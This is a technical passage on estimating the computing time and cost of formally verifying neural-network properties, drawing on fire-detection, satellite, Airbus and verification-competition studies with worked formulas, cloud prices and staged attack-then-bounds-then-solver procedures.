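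The first requirement is that a stronger fire signal must not lower the score. For each of 2,011 recorded backgrounds, Refaeli and colleagues placed a small linear layer in front of the network. The layer takes one number s, multiplies a fixed fire pattern by s and adds it to the background. The property is

for every s in [1, 2], f(s) ≥ f(1),

so each query has a single free input, although the network itself receives 1,250 pixel values. The authors call this property monotonicity, but it is weaker than the usual definition. The score may rise and then fall again as long as it stays above its value at s = 1.

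Each query ran on one processor with the verifier α,β-CROWN, and all 2,011 finished within five minutes:

| Result for signal strength | Queries | Share | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | 1,134 | 56.39% | 236.8 s |
| Refuted | 877 | 43.61% | 211.6 s |
| All | 2,011 | 100% | 225.8 s |

The total is about 126 processor-hours. Because no query took more than 300 seconds and the mean is 226, the times must be fairly even, and a small sample would have predicted the total well. Proofs took only 25 seconds longer than refutations on average. Most of the time may therefore go into work that every query needs, such as loading and preparing the network. The published averages aren't enough to confirm this, but a pilot run that times the stages separately would show whether it is true.

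The second requirement concerns blur. A distant fire is smaller than one pixel, but the optics spread its energy over a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, and the spread differs slightly between sensors. The detector's score must stay above the alarm threshold for every permitted combination of four numbers: the fire's horizontal and vertical position within the pixel, its intensity and the amount of blur.

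The manufacturer's blur function contains operations that verifiers don't support, so Refaeli and colleagues trained a second network with 18,521 parameters to imitate it and placed it in front of the detector. They found that its errors on training and validation data were smaller than the sensor noise, but they have not yet formally verified the network. The proofs therefore apply to the imitation of the blur function.

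These queries ran on one graphics processor (GPU) each, with a limit of four hours. This time most of them did not finish:

| Result for blur | Queries | Mean time | GPU-hours | Share of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 212 | 43.5 s | 3 | under 0.1% |
| Proved | 548 | 8,014 s | 1,220 | 20% |
| Timeout | 1,251 | 14,400 s | 5,004 | 80% |
| All | 2,011 | 11,146 s | about 6,200 | 100% |

The last two columns and the mean in the bottom row do not come from the study. They follow from the published counts and averages, with every timeout counted at the full 14,400 seconds. Refaeli and colleagues report a mean of 2,188.41 seconds for all queries instead. Their figure can be reproduced exactly by counting the timeouts as zero:

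(212 × 43.50 + 548 × 8,013.98 + 1,251 × 0) / 2,011 = 2,188.4 seconds.

The choice of calculation changes the apparent cost by a factor of five:

| Treatment of the 1,251 timeouts | Mean | Total for 2,011 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as zero | 2,188 s | 1,222 GPU-hours |
| Left out of the average | 5,791 s | 3,235 GPU-hours |
| Counted as four hours each | 11,146 s | 6,226 GPU-hours |

An engineer who used the published mean to estimate the computing time for a similar project would use up that time after about a fifth of the queries.

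Refaeli and colleagues also give two figures for the number of blur queries: a subset of 1,698 backgrounds in the set-up and 2,011 in the results. The larger number is more plausible, because the counts for the three outcomes add up to 2,011 and only dividing by 2,011 gives the reported mean. Even if the other 313 queries never ran and were counted as timeouts, the mean would be about 10,500 seconds, which would not change the conclusion.

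The detector is the same in both sets, and the blur network adds only 20% to the number of network parameters. Yet when the property had four free parameters instead of one, the mean time rose from 226 seconds on one processor to 11,146 seconds on one GPU, a factor of about 50. This ratio doesn't isolate the effect of the three extra free parameters, because the hardware differs and the blur queries also include an extra network and a different output condition. A GPU usually makes this verifier faster and costs more per hour, so the ratio in money is probably larger than 50. Refaeli and colleagues conclude that the dimension and structure of the property strongly influence the difficulty, in addition to the detector itself. A pilot run therefore needs a separate sample for each type of property, even when the network is the same.

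Retraining the detector can also change the verification time. If it made the 212 refuted blur properties true, and their proofs took as long as the average proof, the total would rise by about 470 GPU-hours.

The engineers could have learned most of this from a small pilot run. Testing 30 random blur queries would have taken about 93 GPU-hours and would probably have shown an unresolved share between 45% and 80%. Testing 100 would have taken about 310 GPU-hours and given the share to within about ten percentage points. Either result would have let them conclude, before using the other 5,900 GPU-hours, that a four-hour limit leaves a large part of the set unresolved.

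### A satellite fault detector with no unresolved queries

At the other extreme, some networks are so small that a complete verifier always finishes. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) studied a fault detector for reaction wheels, the spinning disks that turn a satellite. Two of its components are neural networks, each with one hidden layer of ten ReLU neurons. Each detects one type of fault, C or D, and grades its urgency from one to three.

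With ten neurons there are at most 1,024 cases to check, and Marabou gave a conclusive answer to every query. There can still be many queries, because each combination of time series, perturbation and strength needs up to three, one for each other class the network could choose. Longuet and colleagues tested six kinds of perturbation, including random noise, missing data and a slowly drifting sensor. For 300 series and a single strength of each perturbation, that makes up to 300 × 6 × 3 = 5,400 queries. They don't report running times, so we can't use the study to estimate how long verification would take in another project.

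Their sampling is an example of stratification. To test the network for fault C on series without that fault, they took 50 series from each of six groups: normal operation, two urgency levels of fault A and three of fault D. This gives every group the same precision, but the sample's plain average isn't the average over the data. The labelled data include 2,000 normal series but only 683 with fault A and 875 with fault D, with each fault's series spread over three urgency levels. Normal series therefore make up about 60% of these six groups but only 17% of the sample. To estimate the mean time per property for the whole set, an engineer would have to weight each group's mean by the group's share of the set.

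The study also includes the time spent preparing inputs, which a verifier's own timer wouldn't measure. Before the networks receive any data, a signal-processing program turns each time series into a histogram, and no available tool could analyse that program formally. Longuet and colleagues therefore perturbed each series ten times, processed the results and verified the box containing the ten histograms. With more than ten repetitions, the box changed little while the running time rose sharply. A pilot run should time this preparation separately, because every property needs it and a faster verifier won't reduce it.

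The box only approximates the set of histograms that the perturbation could produce. It may miss some of them and include others that the perturbation couldn't produce. A proof for the box therefore supports the claim that the detector tolerates the perturbation, but does not establish it.

### Why competition results cannot replace a pilot run

A pilot run is still worthwhile even if the annual verification competition, which publishes results for many networks and tools, includes a similar benchmark. In 2026 the competition's 30 benchmarks had 3,618 queries in total, fewer than the 4,022 in the two veriFIRE sets.

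Its rules serve a different purpose. The six-hour cap on each benchmark forces short time limits when there are many queries. Ladner and colleagues explain that the ACAS Xu benchmark uses 116 seconds per query for this reason. With veriFIRE's limit of four hours, there would be room for just one blur query. (Two benchmarks exceeded the cap in 2026, with 11.5 and 15 hours.)

A correct answer also earns a verifier ten points whether it takes one second or almost the whole time limit. Developers who want to win therefore have a reason to resolve as many queries as possible within the limit, but little reason to reduce the mean time. For a project with a million queries, the mean time may matter more.

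The organisers also measure each tool's startup time and adjust the time limits for it. In 2026, startup took between 0.9 and 10.9 seconds, and 5.6 seconds for α,β-CROWN. The published times for easy queries are far shorter, so they evidently exclude startup. For example, α,β-CROWN is listed at about 0.3 seconds for many refuted ACAS Xu properties, but an engineer who restarts the program for each query would wait about 6 seconds, nearly 20 times as long. Startup time is negligible for a query that takes an hour, but large sets of similar properties often consist of easy queries.

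The choice of queries is also a problem, because benchmark designers often remove easy queries to better distinguish good verifiers from bad ones. The CIFAR-100 benchmark, which uses small photographs in 100 classes, leaves out every image that a basic bounding method could verify. Another benchmark uses networks that were altered to make more neurons unstable without changing the outputs.

The effect can be large, as one 2026 benchmark on image classifiers shows. Its designer, Konstantin Kaulen, first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 (4.99%) timed out. He then sorted the queries by running time and chose ten per network for the competition, including three that had timed out. Timeouts made up 30% of the benchmark, six times their share in the full set. In the competition, which allowed six minutes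 per query on average, α,β-CROWN resolved 38 of the 60 queries (63%). Anyone relying on this result alone would badly underestimate the share of queries the verifier can resolve in a random sample from the same networks.

In Kaulen's full set of measurements, results also transfer poorly between similar networks. Two of the networks have the same training data and perturbation size and differ mainly in width. The verifier timed out on 6.58% of properties for the narrower network and 14.33% for the wider one. At 1,000 seconds each, the timeouts alone add 66 and 143 seconds to the mean time per property. For two networks trained to withstand a perturbation four times as large, only about 1.3% of properties timed out, although a larger perturbation usually makes a given network harder to verify. Training can therefore matter more than perturbation size, so an engineer should repeat the pilot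 run after any substantial retraining.

### What the 2026 results show for industrial networks

The solved shares are still informative. On several benchmarks with an industrial or technical application, α,β-CROWN, the winner, left almost nothing unresolved:

| Benchmark | Queries | Average limit | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved | Solved by PyRAT (third place) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 186 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 | 100% |
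| Collins remaining useful life | 62 | 348 s | 45 | 17 | 0 | 100% |
| Collins network with 1.2 million inputs | 6 | 1 hour | 0 | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| Aircraft taxiing | 60 | 15 min | 59 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| NN4Sys computer systems | 194 | 111 s | 194 | 0 | 0 | 84% |
| Power-grid optimisation | 69 | 10 min | 62 | 6 | 1 | 58% |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 | 2% |

The counts of proved, refuted and unresolved properties come from α,β-CROWN. Each average limit is the benchmark's total time divided by its number of queries.

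A verifier can solve 100% of the queries without proving any property, because a counterexample also counts as a solution. All six queries on the larger Collins network ended with a counterexample, as did every traffic-sign query that any verifier solved. These results show that verifiers can find faults in such networks within the time limit, but not how long the proofs needed for certification would take.

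For the networks that estimate remaining useful life, the closest match to the bearing example, seven verifiers solved all 62 queries. This is good evidence that current tools can handle networks of this type, which have between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters. The result gives only an upper bound on the time per query. Every query finished within its limit, so the mean must be below 348 seconds, but it could be one second or five minutes. The robustness queries also let only 2 to 16 of the 400 to 800 inputs vary, so the solved share may not apply to a project whose requirement lets all of them vary at once.

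The time needed to verify an ACAS Xu property depends heavily on the verifier. PyRAT needed one to two seconds for most queries. It completed one proof in 2.1 seconds, while ACT, another verifier, took 99 seconds on the same type of machine. Verifiers' relative speeds can also change from one query to the next. PyRAT and α,β-CROWN both took about 13 seconds for one difficult proof, but another took PyRAT 25 seconds and α,β-CROWN less than 4.

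Published times also go out of date quickly. Ladner and colleagues recall that the original ACAS Xu queries took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 within the limit of about two minutes. An engineer who relied on the 2017 times would reject a method that now works well for these networks.

Most of the published results come from tools that their own developers configured. To show what a user without special expertise might achieve, Kaulen also entered SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that searches for counterexamples and then tries to prove the property with linear bounds, without splitting. It solved 149 of 150 queries on malware classifiers, but only about half on ACAS Xu and 13% on the NN4Sys networks. The competition is therefore most useful for deciding which verifiers to include in a pilot run. For example, nnenum was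 one of the seven tools that solved every query on remaining useful life, but it solved only 11% on the NN4Sys networks, so it would be a poor choice for similar networks.

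## Calculating the total time and cost

The number of properties and the mean time from the pilot run are enough to estimate how long the full set will take:

T = N × R × (t₀ + m) / (P × u).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T | elapsed time |
| N | number of properties |
| R | number of full runs, including repeats after changes |
| t₀ | startup time per query |
| m | mean solving time, with each timeout at its full limit |
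| P | number of workers, each running one query at a time |
| u | share of the time that the workers are busy |

A worker is a processor or GPU together with the memory its query needs. The numerator is the total work in worker-seconds, and the denominator is how much of that work the workers complete per second.

Startup time and runs for retrained networks are easy to count twice. If the pilot run's times already include startup, t₀ is zero. If N already includes a retrained network as a separate network, R should not include the run for that network.

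The estimated total has the same relative error as the estimated mean. In the earlier example with a mean of 101 seconds, a pilot run of 100 queries left an uncertainty of about 60 seconds either way. Running 100,000 queries on one worker could therefore take between 47 and 186 days, and a cautious engineer would plan for 186.

### The mean time a project can afford

Before running any queries, the engineer can turn the formula round to find the largest mean solving time that fits the schedule:

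m = T × P × u / (N × R) − t₀.

Suppose that a project has 64 workers, keeps them busy 80% of the time and can wait five days. This gives it 64 × 0.8 × 432,000 seconds, or about 22 million worker-seconds. A million properties can then take about 22 seconds each, including startup:

| Properties | Affordable time with one full run | With five full runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.1 hours | 74 minutes |
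| 100,000 | 221 s | 44 s |
| 1,000,000 | 22 s | 4.4 s |
| 80,007,984 (every set of three pixels in one small image) | 0.28 s | 0.06 s |

With a million properties and five full runs, the time available for each query is less than the 5.6 seconds α,β-CROWN takes to start. A project that restarts this verifier for every query would miss its deadline even if the proofs took no time.

### From seconds to centuries

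The next table gives the total for one worker that is always busy. The 7-millisecond figure comes from work on sharing computation between similar properties, which a later section covers. The other two figures are the mean times for veriFIRE's signal-strength and blur queries.

| Mean time per property | 1,000 properties | 100,000 properties | 1,000,000 properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 ms | 7 seconds | 12 minutes | 1.9 hours |
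| 226 s | 63 hours | 261 days | 7.2 years |
| 11,146 s | 129 days | 35 years | 353 years |

A method that takes minutes per property can still work for a million properties. The 7.2 years is the time on a single processor, and separate queries can run in parallel because none depends on another's result. The steps of a closed-loop analysis are an exception. Refaeli and colleagues ran their queries as independent jobs on a cluster. On 1,000 processors, a million queries of 226 seconds each take about 2.6 days. With the 80% busy share from the example above, 654 processors would finish in five days.

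Checking a million properties at minutes each is therefore feasible if the project can get several hundred processors for a few days. It is much harder when each property takes hours. At 11,146 seconds each, a million queries would occupy 1,000 GPUs for 129 days, and about 622,000 properties would still be unresolved if the results matched those of the blur queries. A larger N can also cancel the benefit of parallel workers. At 226 seconds per set, checking the 80 million sets of three pixels in one image would take 1,000 processors about seven months.

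### What a million queries cost in the cloud

Renting more machines shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the amount of work. Because cloud providers charge for machine time, 1,000 machines for 2.6 days cost the same as 100 machines for 26 days. The cost is

cost = price per worker-hour × N × R × (t₀ + m) / (3,600 × u),

with the times in seconds. A million queries of 226 seconds need about 62,800 worker-hours.

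The price of a worker-hour depends largely on memory. Refaeli and colleagues allocated one processor and 64 GB of memory to each signal-strength query. On Google Cloud's *General-purpose machine type family* price list, the memory in C4 standard and high-memory machines is fixed by the number of virtual processors (vCPUs), so a project that needs about 64 GB for one query has to rent eight vCPUs. The table uses on-demand list prices from September 2026 and assumes one query per machine, no idle time and processors as fast as those in the study.

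| C4 machine | vCPUs | Memory | Price per hour | Cost of a million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard-2 | 2 | 7 GiB | $0.097 | $6,100 |
| highmem-2 | 2 | 15 GiB | $0.128 | $8,100 |
| highmem-4 | 4 | 31 GiB | $0.261 | $16,400 |
| highmem-8 | 8 | 62 GiB | $0.521 | $32,700 |

The verifier may have used far less than the 64 GB allocated to it. If the queries fit into 7 GiB, the cost falls by four fifths. An engineer should therefore record the peak memory use of each query in the pilot run. If eight queries fit on the largest machine at once, the cost could fall to about $4,100, though they would probably slow each other down. The provider also charges for idle time, so if workers are busy 80% of the time, the cost rises from $32,700 to $40,900.

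Discounts can affect the cost as much as memory does. Providers sell spare capacity as "spot" machines, which they can take back at short notice. According to Google Cloud's *Memory-optimized pricing*, spot prices are 60–91% below the on-demand price for most machine types. This would reduce the $32,700 cost to between $2,900 and $13,100. Spot machines suit large sets of short queries, since an interruption loses only the query in progress, but interrupting one of the four-hour blur queries could lose hours of work.

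The $32,700 may be a small part of the cost of certifying an aircraft system, but too much for a research group. Ladner and colleagues already describe the cost of running all the competition entries on rented machines as high, and they have published their evaluation platform so that teams can test on their own servers. The time limits in the 2026 competition add up to 147.5 hours per verifier, or about 1,900 machine-hours for all 13. The million queries would need 33 times as many hours, though on smaller machines without a GPU.

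### Licences

Software licences can limit P before the hardware does. If a verifier depends on a commercial solver whose licence allows 20 simultaneous processes, 1,000 machines can run only 20 queries at a time, and the run would take 131 days instead of 2.6.

Many verifiers in the 2026 competition need external licences. α,β-CROWN requires the commercial optimiser Gurobi for some benchmarks, and NeuralSAT and Vibecheck, which came second, also list it. CORA and NNV need MATLAB. PyRAT is closed-source, with a free licence for academic research, so a company would have to ask about terms. n2v and SuperSimple need no external licence, but they solved far fewer queries than the leading tools. The pilot run can show whether α,β-CROWN ever calls Gurobi on the project's properties. If it never does, the full run may not need the licence.

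### Startup time and minimum charges

A startup time of five seconds per query adds five million seconds, or 58 processor-days, to a set of a million queries. At the startup times Ladner and colleagues measured, the added time is 10 days for nnenum, 65 for α,β-CROWN and 126 for ACT.

Starting α,β-CROWN adds 2.5% to the time of a 226-second query, but it takes 800 times as long as solving a 7-millisecond one. A million of these short queries would take 65 days on one worker if the verifier restarted for each, instead of 1.9 hours. An engineer can avoid the restarts by starting the verifier once on each worker, loading the network and then checking one property after another. Not every tool offers this mode. The competition runs each query through a separate call to the tool's script, and Ladner and colleagues list batch processing only as an idea for future years. The engineer may therefore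 have to write a small program around the verifier's code library.

Starting a new cloud machine for each query is even more wasteful. AWS (*Amazon EC2 On-Demand Pricing*) and Google Cloud (*Compute Engine* pricing) both charge for at least one minute per machine. A million queries of 7 milliseconds would be billed as at least a million machine-minutes, or about $1,600 on the smallest machine in the table above. Running them all in sequence on one such machine, without restarting the verifier, takes less than two hours and costs about 20 cents.

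### Repeated runs

Earlier proofs do not automatically carry over when engineers retrain a network or quantise it (store its weights with fewer bits so that it runs on smaller hardware). The quantised network computes slightly different outputs, so a project that deploys it must verify that version.

Verification often leads to retraining. Refaeli and colleagues look for the cause of each counterexample, such as a background texture, and use what they find to choose new training data. In their signal-strength set, 44% of the properties were false, so at least one more run was almost certain. Planning for R = 1 means assuming that the first version of the network will pass.

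Ten full runs of the million-query example on 1,000 of the largest machines in the table would take 26 days and cost $327,000. The engineers can avoid most of this time and cost by testing intermediate versions on a random sample of the properties. If they check 1% of the properties on each of the first nine versions and all of them on the tenth, R is 1.09 and the cost is about $35,700. Verifying a sample doesn't prove the other properties, but it can show that a version still has many faults and isn't worth a full run.

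If a requirement changes but the network stays the same, only some queries may need to be rerun. As with different perturbation sizes, old counterexamples still refute a stricter requirement and old proofs still cover a less strict one, so only the other properties need new queries. If results split in the same proportions as in the signal-strength set, a stricter requirement would mean rerunning 564,000 of a million queries, and a less strict one 436,000.

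### What more workers cannot fix

However many workers a project has, the run can't finish before its longest query does. If each free worker immediately takes the next query, the elapsed time is at most

total work / P + longest query.

For a million queries of up to five minutes each on 1,000 processors, the second term adds at most five minutes to 2.6 days. For the 2,011 blur queries on 1,000 GPUs, it could add four hours to 6.2 hours. With 2,011 GPUs, every query could start at once, but the run would still take four hours because of the timeouts. The GPUs would be busy only 77% of the time, and any additional GPUs would be idle.

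Adding workers also doesn't change the number of unresolved properties. The 1,251 blur queries that timed out would still time out with more GPUs in total if each query were still limited to one GPU and four hours. Refaeli and colleagues use such cases mainly to adjust the verification, for example by changing the input limits or the verifier's heuristics.

### Splitting one hard query across many machines

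A project can also assign several workers to the same query. Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, developed a method for this called Split-and-Conquer and built it into the verifier Marabou. It works as follows:

1. The program divides the query into as many sub-queries as there are processors and gives each a short time limit.
2. If a sub-query times out, the program divides it into four smaller ones, each with a limit 1.5 times as long.
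3. The program stops when it finds a counterexample or has proved every remaining part.

Each sub-query that times out is wasted work. With these settings, fewer than a quarter of the calls can time out when the property is true, but those that do may take up a larger share of the time.

The benefit of splitting a query across processors depends on how evenly the work divides. Wu and colleagues give an example in which one split produces parts that take 10 and 300 seconds, and another produces parts that take 150 and 160. The total is 310 seconds either way, but two processors finish after 300 seconds with the first split and 160 with the second. They also found that for many splits, at least one part takes about as long as the original query, or longer.

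The program can split either the range of an input or the two cases of an unstable neuron. Wu and colleagues compared both methods, on eight processors per query, with ordinary Marabou on one. Each query had a limit of one hour:

| Networks | Queries | Solved on one processor | Solved on eight, splitting inputs | Solved on eight, splitting neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (5 inputs) | 180 | 141 | 175 | 170 |
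| Aircraft taxiing (128 or 2,048 inputs) | 200 | 175 | 144 | 181 |
| Handwritten digits (784 inputs) | 300 | 151 | 97 | 203 |
| All | 680 | 467 | 416 | 554 |

Splitting inputs worked best on ACAS Xu, but on the image networks it solved fewer queries than a single processor did. When a network has hundreds of inputs, halving one input's range stabilises few neurons, so each half is almost as hard to solve as the original query. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes a default that splits inputs only when the network has ten or fewer. Marabou also has a "portfolio" mode, in which each worker tries the same query with a different random seed.

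For a large set of properties, even the better method uses processors inefficiently. If every unsolved query used its full hour, the runs on one processor took about 263 processor-hours, and those that split neurons on eight processors took about 1,310. The split runs therefore used five times as much computing to get 19% more answers. Eight processors that each work on a different query can complete nearly eight times as many queries as one, so it makes sense to try each query on a single processor first and split only those that remain unresolved.

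Using many more machines can help with a few important queries. Wu and colleagues took five of the hardest true ACAS Xu properties that Marabou could prove within two hours on four processors, and ran them on up to 1,000 cloud workers. The mean time fell in proportion to the number of workers up to more than a hundred, and levelled off only at a few minutes. However, they call the experiment preliminary, and it tested only queries already known to finish, on networks with five inputs.

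The result doesn't extend to queries that show no sign of finishing, because branch and bound takes exponential time in the worst case, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) also notes. If each additional unstable neuron doubles the work, 1,000 workers can handle only about ten more unstable neurons than one worker in the same time. Adding workers is also impractical for many queries at once. Giving each of the 1,251 unresolved blur queries 100 GPUs for four hours would take up to 500,000 GPU-hours, about 80 times as much as the original run, with no guarantee of an answer.

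## Using fast checks first and slow ones last

An engineer can reduce the total computation by running a complete verifier only on the properties that faster methods can't settle. Usually, the engineer first searches for counterexamples, then tries an incomplete verifier on the remaining properties, and finally runs the complete verifier on those still unresolved.

### What each stage can settle

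The simplest way to look for a counterexample is to test random inputs from the region, but a gradient attack is usually more effective. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a common gradient attack, starts from a point in the region and calculates which small change to the inputs would move the output fastest towards a violation. It makes that change, returns to the nearest point in the region if it has left it, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps.

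If the attack finds a violation, the property is false and needs no further work; otherwise, it remains open. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark, SoundnessBench, with deliberately hidden counterexamples that PGD has difficulty finding. SobolBox, a tool in the same competition, reports a property as true if the range of outputs it found by sampling and optimisation contains no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", so an engineer should not record them as proofs.

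The incomplete verifier computes bounds on the output, for example with the sloping lines described earlier. Any property it proves needs no further checking. The rest go to the complete verifier, which may still leave some unresolved at the time limit.

SuperSimple, the basic verifier that Kaulen entered in the 2026 competition, uses only the first two stages. On the 3,373 queries of the main track, it found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. SuperSimple thus found 85% as many counterexamples but only 27% as many proofs. Its share of proofs may be much higher on an unfiltered industrial set, because several benchmark designers had removed properties that simple bounds can prove.

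### The cost of a million properties

Suppose that an attack refutes 5% of a million properties, linear bounds prove another 90%, and the complete verifier needs four minutes for each of the rest:

| Stage | Properties received | Time each | Settled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1,000,000 | 10 ms | 50,000 refuted | 2.8 hours |
| Linear bounds | 950,000 | 10 ms | 900,000 proved | 2.6 hours |
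| Complete verifier | 50,000 | 4 minutes | depends on the time limit | 3,333 hours |

Ten milliseconds is realistic for a small network. In experiments covered in the next section, 750,000 approximate queries took about 50 to 145 minutes. The first two stages together take 5.4 hours. Sending every property to the complete verifier would take 66,667 processor-hours, about 20 times as long as the staged procedure. On the 64 workers from the earlier example, the staged procedure would take less than three days instead of 54.

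Almost all of the remaining cost comes from the last stage, so the total depends on the share of properties that reach it:

| Share left for the complete verifier | Properties | Total for all three stages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 72 hours |
| 1% | 10,000 | 672 hours |
| 5% | 50,000 | 3,339 hours |
| 20% | 200,000 | 13,339 hours |
| 50% | 500,000 | 33,339 hours |

Making the first two stages twice as fast would save less than three hours, while reducing the share of properties left for the last stage from 5% to 4% would save 667 hours. Even if the first two stages took ten times as long, settling about 730 more properties in them would make up for the extra time.

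However, spending more computation on the bounds doesn't always settle more properties. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) compares one and ten rounds of tightening in Marabou. With ten rounds, Marabou verified 301 queries instead of 298 but took 37% longer, and the number verified didn't change for four of the six networks. The pilot run should therefore compare two or three bound settings.

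An engineer can also add a stage between the linear bounds and the complete verifier. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) describes a method that treats only some of the unstable neurons exactly, typically 21 to 24, and approximates the others. This gave better bounds for the time spent than treating every neuron exactly and stopping at a time limit. An extra stage saves time if

time per query < share it settles × time the later stages would need for those properties.

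An extra stage that takes 20 seconds per property, run before a complete verifier that takes four minutes, saves time only if it settles more than one in twelve of the properties it receives.

The factor of 20 in the example depends on two assumptions, one of which is that the properties left for the last stage take four minutes each. These properties are probably harder than average, so the engineer has to time a sample of them separately.

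The other assumption is that the complete verifier would spend four minutes on each easy property. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, studied three complete verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, that all start with their own attack and quick bounds. If such a verifier takes six seconds on each of the 950,000 easy properties, mostly to start up, running it on every property takes about 4,900 hours. Separate stages then save a third of the time instead of 95%.

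### The Airbus study of stress in aircraft parts

Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024), in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, timed the staged procedure on an industrial problem. Airbus wants to adapt maintenance to the loads each aircraft has experienced, but simulating the resulting stress takes too much computing, so it is developing neural networks that estimate the stress. Airbus had previously checked the networks' stability by sampling inputs around each data point, which was slow and covered the region only partially.

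The networks in the study have 216 inputs for the loads, two hidden layers of 165 ReLU neurons and 81 outputs for the stress in different places. Ducoffe and colleagues trained five versions for between 2 and 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). They then checked local robustness at 1,000 test points that represent the operating domain. Each input could vary by up to 5% of its value. An output between −10 and 10 was allowed to change by at most 1, and any other output by at most 5% of its value. A point passed only if all 81 outputs stayed within these limits.

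The attack stage used PGD on each output separately, once to push it too high and once to push it too low. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, then computed linear bounds. The complete verifier translated the remaining problems into mixed-integer linear programs and solved them with Gurobi. These programs combine linear constraints with yes-or-no decisions for the neurons. All runs used one Apple M2 Pro computer with 32 GB of memory.

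Ducoffe and colleagues report running times for two of the networks:

| Methods used on the 1,000 points | Network trained for 2 epochs | Network trained for 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete verifier only | 267 s | 1,091 s |
| Bounds, then complete verifier | 267 s | 827 s |
| Attack, then complete verifier | 19.8 s | 580 s |
| All three stages | 16.6 s | 320 s |

Using all three stages was 16 times as fast as using the complete verifier alone for one network and 3.4 times as fast for the other. The three stages together produced a proof or a counterexample for every point. Computing bounds without running an attack saved no time on the 2-epoch network, because the property was false at nearly all the points the bounds left undecided, and the complete verifier was slow to find counterexamples.

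The difference between the two networks comes almost entirely from the last stage:

| Stage | 2-epoch network | 500-epoch network |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 442 refuted in 10.7 s | 448 refuted in 11.5 s |
| Linear bounds | 554 proved in 2.0 s | 529 proved in 1.9 s |
| Complete verifier | 4 proved in 3.9 s | 23 proved in 307 s |

For the 500-epoch network, 23 of the 1,000 points (2.3%) took 96% of the time. Those points needed 13.3 seconds each, while the complete verifier averaged 1.1 seconds over all 1,000. Using that overall average to estimate the time for the last stage would have given 25 seconds instead of 307.

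At the same rates, a million points would take about 89 hours on this one computer with the staged procedure, or 303 hours with the complete verifier alone. So a million properties would not rule out formal verification for a network of this size.

These times may not apply to a finished product, because the networks were research prototypes and the property was false at almost half of the points. The attack found every counterexample, so none were left for the complete verifier to find. Ducoffe and colleagues expect counterexamples to become harder to find and running times to rise as they make the networks more stable. Airbus has published the code as AIROBAS. Engineers with similar networks can use it to repeat the measurements, define their own properties and add other verifiers.

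The study also suggests a way to speed up the attacks. Some outputs were much easier to push out of their limits than others, so attacking those first on the next version of the network would refute many false points sooner. This would save no time on true points, because the program must try all 162 attacks before it moves on to the bounds.

### Keeping the network loaded and grouping queries on a GPU

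The first two stages are fast only if the program keeps the network loaded between queries. It should also save each result immediately, because otherwise a crash could lose thousands of them.

Because the properties also share the same weights, a GPU can attack thousands of regions, or compute bounds for them, at the same time. The program stacks the regions into one array, and each layer processes the whole group in one operation. Memory limits the size of the group. For a network like the one at Airbus, the largest table of coefficients has 330 rows (an upper and a lower bound for each of 165 neurons) and 216 columns. At four bytes per number, this table takes about 0.3 MB per property, or about 3 GB for 10,000 properties.

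In the last stage, grouping different properties helps less, because branch and bound already produces many cases for a single query. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) notes that GPU-based verifiers use the whole GPU for one query, while CPU-based verifiers can run a separate query on each processor core. A GPU verifier can therefore finish each query faster but take longer to finish the full set.

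In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues offered teams a machine with one GPU or, at equal cost, one with 64 virtual processors and 256 GB of memory. If a query needs only one of those processors and 4 GB, the second machine can run 64 queries at once. A GPU verifier that takes 10 seconds per query then costs about as much per query as a CPU verifier that takes almost 11 minutes, provided the parallel queries don't slow each other down.

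PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness (proofs that account for rounding errors) only for analyses on a CPU. A project that needs this guarantee could use a GPU to find counterexamples and identify the easy properties, then repeat the proofs on a CPU.

### Choosing the time limit

The time limit matters most in the last stage. To choose it, the engineer needs pilot-run times for a random sample of the properties that the fast stages did not decide. For any limit L up to the pilot run's limit, the mean time per property is the average of min(tᵢ, L), where tᵢ is the recorded time for property i.

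In the following invented example, the sample has 100 queries. Sixty finish within a minute, after 20 seconds on average. Another 15 take about 2 minutes, 10 take about 500 seconds, 5 take about half an hour, and 10 are still running after an hour. For all 50,000 properties in the last stage, this gives:

| Limit | Mean time | Total | Resolved | Extra computing per extra property resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
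| 1 minute | 36 s | 500 hours | 30,000 | – |
| 4 minutes | 90 s | 1,250 hours | 37,500 | 6 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 215 s | 2,986 hours | 42,500 | 21 minutes |
| 1 hour | 530 s | 7,361 hours | 45,000 | 105 minutes |

Raising the limit from 15 minutes to an hour more than doubles the cost and resolves another 5% of the properties in this stage. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the project can do with unresolved properties. The shorter limit may be enough if the system can fall back on a lookup table, but a project that needs every proof may have to use the longer one.

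A short time limit can be enough for some networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports robustness checks on four image datasets, using α,β-CROWN with a 45-second limit for branch and bound. Between 1% and 5% of the checks in the main experiments timed out. In veriFIRE, 62% of the blur queries timed out after four hours, so a limit that worked in one study is a poor guide for another project.

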